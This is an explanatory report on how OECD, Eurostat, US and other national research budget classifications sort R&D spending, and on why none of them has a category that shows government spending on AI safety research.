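# Official Research Budget Classifications and the Missing Category for AI Safety

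## How governments classify research money

A research budget classification sorts the money a government spends on research and development (R&D) into categories, so that legislators, officials and outside analysts can see where it goes. Most rich countries use several classifications. Some classifications now have a category for artificial intelligence, and the United States publishes a yearly federal total for AI research. None of the main classifications has a category for AI safety research, which is roughly the work of keeping AI systems from doing harm. There is no such category in the statistics of the OECD, the 38-country organisation that writes the international rules for counting research, in those of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, or in the reports on the EU's own research programmes. Anyone who wants to know what a government spends on AI safety therefore has to piece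 the figure together from categories designed for other purposes.

### One budget, several ways to sort it

Statistics Canada, for example, sorts the same federal research money in several ways. *An Analysis of the Classification of Government R&D Funding*, a report by Holbrook and Wixted for Canada's industry ministry, gives the figures for 2006/07. Of roughly C$5.66 billion, C$4.98 billion went to the natural sciences and C$0.68 billion to the social sciences. By performer, universities received C$2.47 billion, the government's own laboratories C$2.15 billion, Canadian companies C$0.71 billion, and everyone else small sums. Other tables break the money down by department, by type of cost, and by the objective the research serves, such as health or defence. A university project on the inner workings of neural networks would be counted in every one of these tables, but no reader could pick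 it out. Holbrook and Wixted point out that the standard international system, set out in the OECD's Frascati Manual, covers how much a government spends and who spends it, but not what the projects are or why anyone is doing them.

The United States divides research money mainly by agency. *Federal Research and Development* (2022), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, counted 33 agencies that funded R&D in fiscal year 2021. The Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services accounted for nearly 80 percent of the estimated $179.5 billion. There is no central research budget, so officials calculate the national total by adding up the agencies' own research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026).

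Congress grants an agency money by appropriation account, and one account typically covers a number of activities or projects, according to GAO's *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005). The accompanying documents divide some accounts much more finely than others. For fiscal 2022, the tables for the Navy's research money listed more than 250 activities, including a $147,000 study of arresting gear, while NASA's science directorate received $7.6 billion with directions from Congress in 21 areas.

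Budget offices also sort research by kind of work. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the President's budget, uses three kinds. *Definitions of Research and Development*, compiled by NCSES, the federal centre for science statistics, gives the official wording. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to gain new knowledge of the foundations of things. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but with a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make new products and processes or improve old ones.

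AI safety work can be basic research, applied research, or experimental development. A theory of how neural networks come to represent goals is basic research, a method for detecting deception by a chatbot is applied research, and turning that method into a working prototype is experimental development. A budget table organized by these categories therefore doesn't help readers find AI safety work. The definitions also change. NCSES's *Statistical Definition of Development Clarified* describes how OMB narrowed "development" in 2016 to match a new edition of the Frascati Manual. GAO reports that $25 billion of Defense Department work dropped out of the R&D figures for that fiscal year. The department had not cut the work, but officials no longer counted it as R&D.

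Budget data show spending on a subject, such as AI safety, only if someone makes it a category. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science, keeps a table of its AI spending by directorate. It lists $342 million for the computing directorate and $20 million for the biology directorate in fiscal 2024, with a request to raise biology to $50 million in fiscal 2026. Readers could not infer the biology figure from the directorate's name or total budget. The White House decided to produce a total for an even narrower subject. OMB's *Columbia River Salmon Budget Crosscut* (2024) adds up what the departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Energy and others spend on restoring salmon and other native fish in one river basin.

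### From request to payment

Research money passes through four stages, sometimes years apart, and official sources publish figures for different stages. A small hypothetical grant shows how this affects the figures.

Suppose a science agency wants to fund a university laboratory to work out how to detect hidden goals in language models. The US fiscal year runs from October to September, so fiscal 2026 began in October 2025. In the budget request for that year, the President asks Congress for $1 million for the project. Congress appropriates $900,000, which the agency may commit at any time in fiscal 2026 or 2027. After a long review of applications, the agency signs a grant for the full $900,000 in November 2026, which creates an obligation, a legal duty to pay. The laboratory draws the money as it needs it. Each payment is an outlay, and the Treasury makes the last one in fiscal 2030.

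| Thousands of dollars | FY2026 | FY2027 | FY2028 | FY2029 | FY2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 1,000 | – | – | – | – |
| Appropriation | 900 | – | – | – | – |
| Obligation | 0 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outlay | 0 | 250 | 300 | 300 | 50 |

The government spent $1 million, $900,000 or nothing on this grant in fiscal 2026, depending on which stage is counted. The Congressional Research Service's *Crosscut Budgets in Ecosystem Restoration Initiatives* compares the last three stages to using a credit card, with the appropriation as the card's limit, the obligation as the signature on the receipt, and the outlay as the payment of the bill.

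In practice, Congress would rarely vote on anything as small as this grant. The grant would be a line in an agency's internal plan for a much larger account, and the agency could change that plan. For fiscal 2022, the NSF could move up to $500,000 from one programme to another without notifying Congress. Time limits also vary. GAO found that the Defense Department, NASA and the NSF had at least two years to commit their research money, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had to do so within the fiscal year and most of the Department of Energy's science money had no deadline. Obligations should therefore follow appropriations more closely at the NIH than elsewhere.

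The gaps between stages can be very large. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the NSF 124 percent more than the President had requested. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the source of the federal AI total, gives the President's request in its 2026 column, although it came out in May 2026, after Congress had settled the appropriations. Its 2025 column uses enacted appropriations and its 2024 column uses final budget authority, the legal power to commit money that an appropriation confers, so the figures in a row are not directly comparable across years.

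Even experts cannot always reconcile official R&D figures. Congress funded fiscal 2025 at the 2024 level, but OMB estimated total federal R&D at $192.2 billion for 2025, compared with an actual $202.3 billion for 2024. The Congressional Research Service says it cannot determine the exact cause. It lists possible reasons, among them that the 2024 figure may include money from earlier years' appropriations or that agencies may have moved funds from research to other activities in 2025.

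### Crosscuts and exclusive categories

A crosscut is a table that gathers spending on one subject from the budgets of many agencies. The salmon table is one, and the US figure for AI research comes from another, the crosscut of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) Program. Crosscuts have no standard design, so compilers must choose which years to cover, which stage of funding to show, and how closely an activity must relate to the subject to be included. The Congressional Research Service considers the last choice difficult because agencies may disagree about whether a project is fully, partly or not at all related to a goal.

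GAO describes how agencies fill in a crosscut for research. Once a year, OMB sends them a data request. Each agency decides which of its activities fall within the subject, and its budget office reports the amounts. A small coordinating office compiles the answers, and the White House science office reviews them. The coordinating office does not tell agencies when they have misclassified an activity or counted something twice. A crosscut's "budget" is the sum of amounts already in the agencies' own appropriations, so it brings no new money.

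The total depends on many separate judgements that outsiders cannot see. The Defense Department, for example, reports nothing to the crosscut on global change research because, it says, its work concerns adaptation and mitigation and amounts to only a few million dollars a year. GAO's *Climate Change*, an audit of OMB's wider reports on climate spending, found that they listed $83 million for the Defense Department in 2003 but had no entry for it in earlier years' reports, and did not explain the change. OMB told GAO that it relied on agency budget offices to submit accurate data. GAO sent out questionnaires on the subject in 2011, and the answers suggested that agencies did not interpret the definitions consistently.

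The NITRD crosscut divides the money into 12 subject categories called Program Component Areas, one of which is AI. NITRD instructs agencies to report each activity under only one area, the one "most specific to that activity." In NITRD's examples, general methods for machine vision go under AI, but work on a robot goes under robotics even if the robot relies on machine vision. Research on how attackers might exploit flaws in an AI system's goals goes under AI, but using AI to improve cybersecurity goes under cybersecurity.

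Exclusive categories can be added together without double counting. GAO's *Need for a Government-Wide Budget Classification Structure for Federal Research and Development* (1977), which proposed classifying the whole federal research budget by national objective, also required each category to exclude every other. The drawback is that work with two purposes is counted under only one. A project that teaches a warehouse robot to stop when its camera picks up something unlike anything in its training data would be robotics, AI and safety research, but the agency would have to report it as robotics. No such rule applies between crosscuts. The Department of Energy reports quantum research both to NITRD and to the separate crosscut for quantum science, so adding the two totals counts some dollars twice.

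### Two senses of AI safety research

People use "AI safety" for different bodies of work, so a funding figure is hard to interpret without knowing which one it covers. The narrow sense covers research whose main aim is to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, loss of control or misuse. It includes alignment (getting systems to pursue what people intend), interpretability (working out how a model works internally), robustness (keeping systems working properly under unusual or hostile inputs) and tests for dangerous capabilities. The broad sense adds work on fairness, privacy, reliability and trustworthiness.

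A project that tests whether a language model could help a novice make a biological weapon fits both senses. One that measures whether a hospital's triage software makes more mistakes with patients from some ethnic groups fits only the broad sense. A project that trains a model to spot cracks in bridges fits neither, because it uses AI to make something else safe and does not study the safety of AI. A keyword search for "AI" and "safety" brings up projects like this by mistake.

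The narrow definition depends heavily on the words "main aim", and US climate spending shows how much such wording can matter. In 2018 GAO reviewed the budget documents of six agencies that accounted for 89 percent of the government's reported climate funding. Of 533 programmes, it found 18 whose primary purpose was to address climate change, and these received about 6 percent of the climate funding the agencies had reported for fiscal 2017. The other programmes had other goals as well. The proportion for AI safety may not be similar, but a count by main purpose and a count of everything relevant may differ by a factor of ten or more.

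### The figure an analyst needs

A usable figure for government spending on AI safety research is a yearly amount that specifies the government, the definition of safety, and the stage of the budget process. People usually want this figure to compare safety research with capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, and loose definitions are most misleading in such comparisons. Suppose a government appropriates $3 billion a year for AI research, of which $60 million counts as safety research under a narrow definition and $300 million under a broad one. A campaigner can say that safety gets 2 percent and a minister can say that it gets 10 percent, and both are correct. The $3 billion also doesn't measure capability research, since it includes the safety work and probably a good deal of research that uses AI to study something else.

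An analyst estimating government spending on AI safety research can first check whether a given piece of safety work counts as research, and in which field, since the official definitions exclude routine testing. The analyst can then consult international statistics by government objective, followed by the US crosscut of AI research. The next steps are to match the safety goals in the US research strategy to budget figures, read the agencies' requests and the reports that accompany appropriations, and search the defence research budget. Added together, the figures from these sources give a range for the United States. EU programme reports and other countries' AI budgets then allow some comparison abroad. If no existing category works, the analyst can design one by drawing on the way earlier US technology budgets counted safety research, systems for tagging spending, and proposals to reserve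 a share of AI research money for safety.

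## Deciding whether AI safety work counts as research, and in which field

In most countries, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) determines whether safety work counts as research. National experts agreed the first edition in 1963, and the 2015 edition is the seventh. The OECD says the manual has become the standard well beyond the OECD's members, partly through the work of UNESCO and the EU. If a government pays for a theory paper, a round of model testing and a guidance document, its R&D statistics may include only the theory paper.

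### The five criteria

The OECD defines R&D as "creative and systematic work" that aims to add to what people know and to find new uses for it. An activity has to meet all five of the following criteria, at least in principle.

| Criterion | The OECD's wording | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | "to be aimed at new findings" | Copying and reverse engineering don't count. Repeating an earlier study can count if it turns up discrepancies. |
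| Creative | "to be based on original, not obvious, concepts and hypotheses" | Routine changes to a product don't count, but a new method for a routine task does. |
| Uncertain | "to be uncertain about the final outcome" | At the outset, nobody can fix the result, the cost or the time precisely. |
| Systematic | "to be planned and budgeted" | The project keeps records, and its purpose and source of money are identifiable. |
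| Transferable or reproducible | "to lead to results that could be possibly reproduced" | Others must be able to use the knowledge. Negative results count, and a company may keep its results secret. |

The creative criterion also requires a human researcher to contribute to the project. An experiment that AI agents plan and run unaided would therefore be hard to classify, and the manual has no example of one.

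The OECD tells statisticians not to count several research-related activities as R&D. These include routine testing of products and materials, upkeep of national standards, and general-purpose data collection such as mapping or unemployment surveys. Policy advice, other close support for legislation, and the administration of research grants are also excluded. Some of these exclusions have an exception for work done as part of a research project. For instance, a routine blood test is medical care, but a special programme of blood tests on patients taking a new drug is R&D, even though the laboratory may treat the samples in exactly the same way. Because the classification depends on the purpose of the tests, it is hard to apply to AI safety, where so much of the work is testing.

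### Five pieces of safety work

Suppose a university group wants to know which internal features of a language model lead it to make false statements, and has to invent an interpretability method to find out. This is R&D, even if the method fails, because the method is new, the group cannot know in advance whether it will work, a grant pays for a planned project, and other researchers can repeat the work from the published paper.

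If the group then spends a year turning its code into a tool for other laboratories, part of that year may be ordinary software work, and statisticians could disagree about how much of it to count as research. The OECD's rule for counting a software project is that "its completion must be dependent on a scientific and/or technological advance", and it excludes adding user functions to existing programs. One statistician might count the whole year because nobody had made such a method work on a very large model before, while another might consider the work a new interface and some debugging, and count only the time before the paper came out.

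Designing a new test for dangerous capabilities is also R&D. Under the manual, laboratories that mainly check products against standards do R&D when their staff devise "new or substantially improved testing methods". A team that wants to test whether a model could help a novice grow a virus does not know at first whether scores on its questions will predict what a novice can do in a laboratory. Finding out is research, including collecting the data. Whether a revised test is "substantially" improved can be hard to judge. If the questions in an old test have leaked and the team writes new ones of the same type, one statistician would call this maintenance, while another would count it as R&D if the team also had to establish that the new questions measure the same ability.

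Running an established test on a newly released model is not R&D, because the OECD excludes "standard testing and benchmarking activities". The uncertainty that matters is about whether a project can reach its goal, and with how much time and money, and an established test involves little of it. Not knowing the model's score in advance does not make the test R&D, just as not knowing a patient's result in advance does not make a routine blood test R&D.

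Competent statisticians are nonetheless more likely to differ on this case than on any other. The same run would count if it were part of a study of how a capability grows from one generation of models to the next. Timing can also matter. By convention, the OECD treats the first three phases of clinical trials as R&D, but counts phase 4, after a drug's approval, only if it brings a further scientific or technological advance. The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), draft guidance on applying the manual to software and machine learning, likens the evaluation of a trained model to a phase 3 trial and its deployment to phase 4. Whether evaluation counts depends on whether the research needs it and what kind of uncertainty it resolves. The UK tax authority, whose rules the OECD summarises in the same draft, accepts testing that feeds back into development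 and rejects testing that merely confirms that a product works. A developer that tests a model before release and retrains it in response could therefore count the cost, while a government institute that runs the same test a week after release probably could not.

Classification can also depend on the kind of institution, because in selected cases the OECD allows an "institutional approach", under which most projects at research institutes and universities qualify as R&D. Suppose a government AI institute spends $10 million a year, of which $3 million goes on designing tests, $5 million on running established ones and $2 million on writing guidance. A statistician would report $10 million of R&D when classifying the institute as a whole, but about $3 million when classifying each project separately. Classifying by project fits the manual better, since the OECD wants secondary activities left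 out if they mainly serve needs other than research, but it requires records that the institute may not keep. The OECD lists testing and standardisation among the areas where differences in treatment have important effects on international comparability.

Drafting a risk management guide is mostly not R&D. The OECD excludes policy advice and the application of established decision-making criteria to policy, but it accepts "efforts aimed at developing improved methodologies for science-based decision making". A guide that gathers good practice from existing standards does not count. If its writers first run an experiment to see whether different companies give the same system the same risk rating, the experiment and the report of its findings count, but the drafting that follows does not. Statisticians could disagree about whether workshops held along the way are consultation or a means of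 collecting research data. The OECD suggests caution, since it sees a significant risk that some socio-economic consultancy is wrongly counted as R&D.

Computing time bought for safety researchers can count as a research cost, although the purchase itself is not a novel or creative activity. Under the OECD's draft, statisticians assessing software that a project buys or builds as an input ask whether the project is R&D, whether it needs the software, and whether the software serves that project alone. The same questions suit computing time, and the draft separately warns against assuming that charges for using digital platforms are R&D. Suppose an institute buys $2 million of computing time and uses 70 percent of it for experiments on new training methods and 30 percent for scoring new models on established tests. Counting only the experiments gives $1.4 million of R&D. A more cautious statistician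 might count nothing if the institute cannot document the split, since the draft sets a presumption against counting shared inputs in full. A ministry's cost of administering a scheme that gives computing time to outside researchers does not count as R&D.

An R&D total can therefore leave out much of what people usually mean by government spending on AI safety, especially where the government mainly contributes testing and guidance. An analyst who wants to include those activities has to add them separately and say so.

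### Where the field classification puts safety

Once work counts as R&D, statisticians can assign it to a field. The manual's list, called the Fields of Research and Development, has 6 broad fields and 42 sub-fields, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Fields of Research and Development classification (FORD)*. No sub-field is named after AI. The OECD groups projects together if their content is similar enough, judging by the knowledge they draw on, what they study, the methods and professions involved, and the area of application.

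The OECD's *Revised Field of Science and Technology (FOS) Classification in the Frascati Manual* (2007) describes the sub-fields in the most detail. Going by its entries, the five cases would be classified roughly as follows.

| Work | Likeliest sub-field | Plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| New interpretability method | Computer and information sciences | Mathematics, if the work is mainly theoretical |
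| Design of a dangerous-capability test | Computer and information sciences | Psychology, which includes human–machine relations, if the test measures how people perform with a model's help |
| Established test, run as part of a study | The field of the study, usually computer and information sciences | – |
| Research behind a risk management guide | Political science, which includes public administration and organisation theory | Economics and business; law; other engineering and technologies |
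| Computing time | The field of the project that uses it | – |

Engineering approaches to safety are spread across still more fields. The OECD puts robotics under electrical engineering and reliability analysis under mechanical engineering. "Other engineering and technologies" covers whatever doesn't fit elsewhere, and the only subject the OECD names there is food and beverages. A project on safety engineering for AI systems could be counted in this category, but nobody could tell from the total.

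Statisticians could cite the OECD's own text to put work on the ethics of AI in any of three sub-fields. Philosophy, ethics and religion is the obvious one, but the OECD excludes the ethics of "specific subfields" from it. The ethics of medical biotechnology, for example, is classified under medical biotechnology, which suggests that the ethics of AI belongs in computer science. But the OECD assigns the "social aspect" of computer science to media and communications.

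Most safety research in the narrow sense, though, is counted under computer and information sciences, where the statistics don't show it separately. Researchers who work on alignment and those who work on making models more capable study the same systems with much the same methods, often in the same departments. They differ in aim, but the classification goes mainly by content. The OECD does define medical and agricultural sciences by their purpose, so a field can in principle be based on an application. But there is no such field for safety, and the international list has no level more detailed than sub-fields such as computer and information sciences. Suppose a country reports $900 million for computer and information sciences, including $15 million for safety research in the narrow sense. If its funders moved all $15 million to research on faster training, the published figure would still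 be $900 million. The next section covers classification by government objective, which sorts research directly by purpose.

Even the $900 million would be uncertain. Statisticians can classify a whole research unit at once, so all of a department's spending may go under one heading. In business R&D, where statisticians rarely use the field list, the OECD finds it hard to separate computer science from software engineering, bioinformatics or computational social science. When the OECD introduced the present sub-fields, it expected that some countries could at first report only the six broad fields. A country that did so would count its alignment research under natural sciences, without separating it from biology or earth sciences.

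### Whether a field for AI is on the way

The OECD's February 2025 draft guidance on software proposes no field for AI or AI safety. According to the draft, NESTI, the working party of national statistical experts in charge of the manual, did not envisage a full revision for the time being. The draft quotes several official definitions of AI but states that it does not propose a way to measure AI within R&D. The final guidance, published in June 2025 after a public consultation, also covers how to apply the existing definitions to software, including machine learning projects. The OECD's page for the manual lists this guidance as a supplement to the 2015 edition and shows no newer edition.

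This could change in two ways. First, the OECD can revise the list of fields without a new edition, because it made the list "subject to continuing revision" through online annexes. The UN Statistics Division records the policy of keeping the broad fields constant while letting sub-fields change as new areas emerge. Second, the OECD's draft leaves the larger questions about software and research to a future major update or to the Blue Sky Forum, a conference on science statistics that the OECD holds every ten years. The OECD (2026) scheduled the latest forum for 14–16 September in Paris, with gaps in the evidence available to policymakers on the agenda. A new category could be raised there, but NESTI would have to work it out and two OECD committees would have to adopt it.

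The last time the OECD added fields, the process took most of a decade. NESTI concluded in 2000 that the list needed review, set up a task force in 2002, discussed drafts in 2004 and 2005, and published the result in 2007. Computer science, which had shared a sub-field with mathematics, got its own, as did nanotechnology. On the advice of a specialist group, the OECD split biotechnology into four sub-fields across engineering, medicine and agriculture, so anyone who wants a biotechnology total has to add them up. AI might well be split in the same way, since it has uses in nearly every field.

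The argument for new fields in 2007, that the old list no longer reflected how science was changing, applies at least as strongly to AI now. A sub-field would give every country the same definition and let readers follow the spending over time. Supporters of a safety field could add that governments cannot tell whether safety research keeps pace with the rest of AI unless someone records it separately.

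The OECD gave several reasons for keeping the number of sub-fields low. New categories can break time series, and they add work for statistical offices and the institutions that fill in the forms. The OECD also considered R&D surveys poorly suited to very detailed questions, for which it pointed to project databases and publication records. The time-series objection is weaker for a single new sub-field. If an AI field stayed within natural sciences, the total for natural sciences would not change, and only computer science would show a break, which a footnote could explain. The reporting burden is a more serious problem, because a university finance office that struggles to separate computer science from engineering is unlikely to separate alignment from other machine learning.

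Exclusive fields also fit AI safety badly because a project with two purposes can go under only one, as with NITRD's exclusive areas. The OECD had the same problem with software, and it advises using an occasional question that does not force respondents to choose between categories. The US business survey asks companies what share of their R&D went into software products or software embedded in other products, whatever else the projects were for. Companies reported nearly 43 percent for 2021.

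Another possibility is to leave the survey alone and classify the projects. *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects* (2021), a proof of concept for the OECD's Fundstat initiative on government-funded research, does this for AI as a whole. Either method could produce a figure for safety without changing the computer science series, but somebody would still have to decide, for each project or company, whether safety was the main aim.

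## Looking for AI safety in statistics sorted by government objective

A classification by purpose is more likely than one by field to separate alignment research from research on faster training, since the two share a field. The OECD and Eurostat both publish yearly figures on government budget allocations for R&D (GBARD), sorted by purpose. But the purposes are broad, such as health, energy and defence, and neither AI nor AI safety is among them.

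### What GBARD counts

Statisticians can measure public research spending in two ways. They can ask the universities, companies and institutes that do the research how much of their money came from the government, or they can go through the government's budget and estimate how much of each item pays for research. GBARD uses the second method because, according to the OECD's Frascati Manual, budget figures are available sooner and researchers often can't say which policy aim their money serves.

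The statistics cover central and regional governments. Countries may leave out local government if the sums are small or the data hard to collect. The OECD suggests basing preliminary figures on the budget the legislature first passes, and final figures on the budget including any changes during the year. It advises against using obligations or payments, though some countries have no other data. The hypothetical grant for research on hidden goals in language models would therefore count in fiscal 2026, the year the legislature appropriated the money.

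Many budget items pay for both research and other things, so compilers multiply them by a coefficient, an estimate of the share that is R&D. They also subtract money that an institute expects to earn from others. In the OECD's example, an institute has a budget of 10 million, but 3 million of that is contract research for outside clients, so only 7 million counts. The OECD recommends leaving out tax relief for companies that do research.

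General university funds need a separate rule. In many countries the education ministry pays universities a block grant, which they divide between teaching and research as they like. In another of the OECD's examples, a government pays a block grant of 100, of which it allocates 30 on research criteria. The university may spend 40 on research one year and 20 the next. GBARD may show 30 in both years, while a survey of the university would show 40 and then 20.

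### The 14 headings and the primary objective

Compilers of these statistics sort the money using the Nomenclature for the Analysis and Comparison of Scientific Programmes and Budgets (NABS), which Eurostat maintains. The current version has 14 headings. For each heading, the right-hand column of the table gives an example of AI safety research, broadly defined, that could belong there.

| | NABS heading | AI safety research that could fit |
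|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exploration and exploitation of the Earth | Reliability of AI weather forecasts |
| 2 | Environment | Errors in AI systems that monitor air pollution |
| 3 | Exploration and exploitation of space | Safe behaviour of self-steering spacecraft |
| 4 | Transport, telecommunication and other infrastructures | Robustness of AI that controls railway signals |
| 5 | Energy | Fail-safes for AI that balances a power grid |
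| 6 | Industrial production and technology | Reliability of AI that runs a chemical plant |
| 7 | Health | Detection of scans that diagnostic AI has misread |
| 8 | Agriculture | Robustness of driverless tractors |
| 9 | Education | Accuracy of AI tutors |
| 10 | Culture, recreation, religion and mass media | Fake AI-made footage in news broadcasting |
| 11 | Political and social systems, structures and processes | Discrimination by software that decides benefit claims |
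| 12 | General advancement of knowledge: R&D financed from general university funds | A professor's alignment work on basic university funding |
| 13 | General advancement of knowledge: R&D financed from other sources | A research council grant on interpretability |
| 14 | Defence | Robustness of target recognition in drones |

Only headings 12 and 13 have sub-headings, one for each broad field of research. Eurostat's *Comparison between NABS 2007 and NABS 1992* (2008), which contains the official text, puts computer science under natural sciences in both headings.

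A project can serve several objectives, but a country reporting to the OECD has to classify it under one, the funder's primary objective. The OECD gives the example of a defence ministry that funds fuel cells to power remote military posts. The research involves engineering and energy, but it counts as defence because that is the ministry's purpose in funding it. Likewise, a military aircraft project that the government also hopes will boost exports counts only as defence. Countries may record secondary objectives in their own systems, which the OECD sees as having some use for checking how much the results depend on choosing a single objective.

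Heading 13 takes any research money, other than general university funds, that compilers can't attribute to an objective. AI safety research may often end up there, because no heading covers making a technology safe. Eurostat classifies some research on protection by the type of harm, counting research on industrial accidents as health and research on natural hazards as environment. A statistician could argue by analogy that tests of whether a model helps people spread disease belong under health. But the official text doesn't settle where research on loss of control over AI would go.

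### Six teams with the same problem

Suppose six teams in one EU country each receive €1 million to study how to tell from a neural network's internal activity when its answer is unreliable.

The first team has a research council grant for interpretability. The council approved it as good science, without a more specific aim, so compilers put it under natural sciences in heading 13. If the grant had come from a council programme to help the country's software companies compete, it would go under heading 6, where Eurostat lists competitiveness.

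The second team, at the national AI safety institute, is the hardest to classify, even assuming that all of its €1 million counts as R&D. The government founded the institute to protect the public from dangerous AI, and since no heading covers that aim, heading 13 is the natural default. But if the institute mainly advises ministers, compilers might classify its work under heading 11, as research for public administration. If the industry ministry runs the institute and funds it from a budget line for industrial policy, heading 6 is also defensible. The budget probably has one line for the whole institute, so the choice of heading would apply to all of its research.

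The third team has a contract from the defence ministry, which wants robust AI so that its drones don't mistake a bus for a tank. This work falls under heading 14. Defence ministries also fund civil research, which the OECD asks countries to count under the matching civil heading, so a defence-funded project on diagnostic software for civilian hospitals would count as health.

The fourth team works on medical AI safety. The health ministry pays it to flag scans that a diagnostic system has probably misread, so its funding is counted under heading 7.

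The fifth team is a professor and a few assistants whose salaries come from the university's block grant. By convention, everything funded this way goes under heading 12, even if the professor works only on medical scans. The compilers see only the block grant and a coefficient, not the project.

The sixth team won its money in an EU call on trustworthy AI, and the EU pays it from its own budget. The OECD tells countries to leave out their general contributions to the EU budget unless a part is specifically for R&D, so this €1 million may not appear under any heading in the country's GBARD. The UK, which is outside the EU but pays to take part in its research programme, treats such money differently. *Research and development expenditure by the UK government* (2026), from the Office for National Statistics, reports £1.2 billion for the Horizon Europe research programme and the Copernicus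 satellite programme in 2024. It lists this sum separately from the science ministry's figures because only the overall totals are available.

So about €5 million of the €6 million appears in the statistics, spread over four or five headings. If all six teams switched from safety to making networks faster, the figures would barely change. The defence team's money would still be counted under defence, and the council's grant under general knowledge. Only the institute's money might move to another heading, and probably only if the government changed the institute's purpose.

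The result also depends on how finely a country codes its budget. The OECD wants countries to code at whatever level best reflects the funder's aims, but accepts that some will assign a whole appropriation at once. Suppose two countries each give a research council €400 million, of which €20 million is for medical AI safety. One may put the full €400 million under heading 13, while the other codes programme by programme and puts the €20 million under health. The second would appear to spend €20 million more on health research, though both fund the same work.

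### Whether NABS will get a heading for AI

One argument against a NABS heading for AI is that NABS sorts research by purpose, and AI is a method. The Australian and New Zealand research classification makes this distinction explicit. According to the Australian Research Council's *ANZSRC review outcomes paper*, fields of research follow the methodology, while socio-economic objectives follow the intended purpose or outcome. On this view AI belongs among the fields, but the same argument favours a heading for AI safety, since preventing harm is a purpose.

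NABS is not strictly a list of purposes. The OECD concedes that civil space research generally has no particular objective, but keeps the heading to make reporting easier for countries with large space programmes. Governments that run large AI programmes could ask for a heading on the same grounds.

Eurostat created NABS in 1969 and revised it in 1975, 1983, 1992 and 2007. The 2007 revision made the categories coarser. Work on it began in 2003 or 2004 with a survey of users, and a task force formed in 2005 had instructions to simplify the structure and balance the headings better. The revision removed the sub-headings everywhere except under general knowledge. The 1992 version had a separate line for mathematics and computer science under both general knowledge headings, and Eurostat merged it into natural sciences. The 1992 version also had a line for radioactive waste management, perhaps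 the closest NABS has come to a category for the safety of a technology. Radioactive waste management is now included in energy.

Neither Eurostat nor the OECD appears to have announced a revision, although the OECD describes the list as "subject to potential revision and update". Eionet's *Nomenclature for the analysis and comparison of scientific programmes and budgets* (2023), a copy of Eurostat's code list on the European environment agencies' network, still has the 2007 headings and marks them as valid. The nineteen years since 2007 are already the longest gap between versions. If work started now and took as long as last time, a heading for AI would be unlikely to appear before about 2030, and each country would then need time to recode its budget.

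Statisticians can also count a subject without changing NABS. The International Energy Agency collects its own figures on energy research, which cover more than heading 5 because they include demonstration projects, such as near-commercial prototype plants, and research by state-owned companies. Another approach is to classify individual projects from their descriptions. In *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*, Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues (2025) trained a machine learning model on researchers' own judgements of how far their work served the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, then applied it to project descriptions in the OECD's Fundstat database. A similar model might find safety projects if enough researchers first labelled their own work. It would miss the fifth team's research, though, because general university funds don't come with project descriptions.

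### How Austria, the UK and Australia do it

Countries depart from the international rules, so an analyst should check the national notes before using a figure. The OECD keeps a database of the methods that its members and some other countries use for GBARD, including past changes. Eurostat publishes similar notes for European countries.

Austria follows the manual closely. According to Eurostat's (2023) notes, the unit is a line in the federal budget, and the main source is a table of research-related spending in the budget documents. Statistics Austria, the national statistics office, goes through this table with the ministries, adds missing items, deletes lines that contain no research and checks the coefficients against its two-yearly survey of those who do research. The office published preliminary data for 2021 in June of that year and final data in January 2023. The figures leave out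 funding from Austria's regional governments, so a safety group funded only by those governments would be missing.

*Research and development expenditure by the UK government QMI* (2026), the ONS's guide to its survey method, says that about 140 government units fill in a questionnaire and that the ONS publishes totals by department. The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so any research it reports is counted in that department's total and not shown separately. The Campaign for Science and Engineering, an advocacy group, points out that the UK statistics also attempt a breakdown by socio-economic objective. However, the ONS guide has no rule for AI or for safety institutes.

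A Parliament of Australia table lists A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30, for an AI safety institute within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The department also compiles the country's research budget tables. AuManufacturing's *The SRI Tables* (2024) shows that analysts can split these tables by socio-economic objective, even within major programmes. The 2025–26 tables cover 160 research programmes, according to the department's *What can the 2025–26 SRI Budget Tables tell us about Australian Government*, but that commentary does not explain how the department would classify the institute.

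Australia also matches its programmes to five national research priorities, including reaching net zero and building a secure nation. Unlike NABS, this scheme allows a programme to count towards several priorities. AI is not one of the five. Even if it were, the matching might not reveal much, because 11 very large programmes relate to all five priorities and account for half of the money. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources warns that not all of a programme's funding necessarily serves the priorities it is matched to.

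### What an analyst can take from GBARD

GBARD is most useful as a total for public research funding, against which a safety figure can be compared. Australia's A$29.8 million for its safety institute comes to about A$7.5 million a year, or about 0.05 percent of the A$15.1 billion the government budgeted for R&D in 2025–26. But the A$15.1 billion includes A$4.6 billion of tax relief for companies, which the OECD recommends leaving out. Without it, the total is A$10.5 billion and the institute's share is 0.07 percent. Both percentages are too high as measures of safety research, since some of the institute's work is unlikely to qualify as R&D. GBARD doesn't include a total for AI research, so comparing safety funding with AI research requires the national AI totals covered in a later section.

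Eurostat's table by socio-economic objective is the simplest source for work across countries. AllThatStats' *GBARD by socioeconomic objectives (NABS 2007)* reproduces its layout, which has lines for the total, the civil budget and defence. It gives amounts in euros, as a share of GDP and in other units, and lists the United States, Japan and South Korea as well as European countries.

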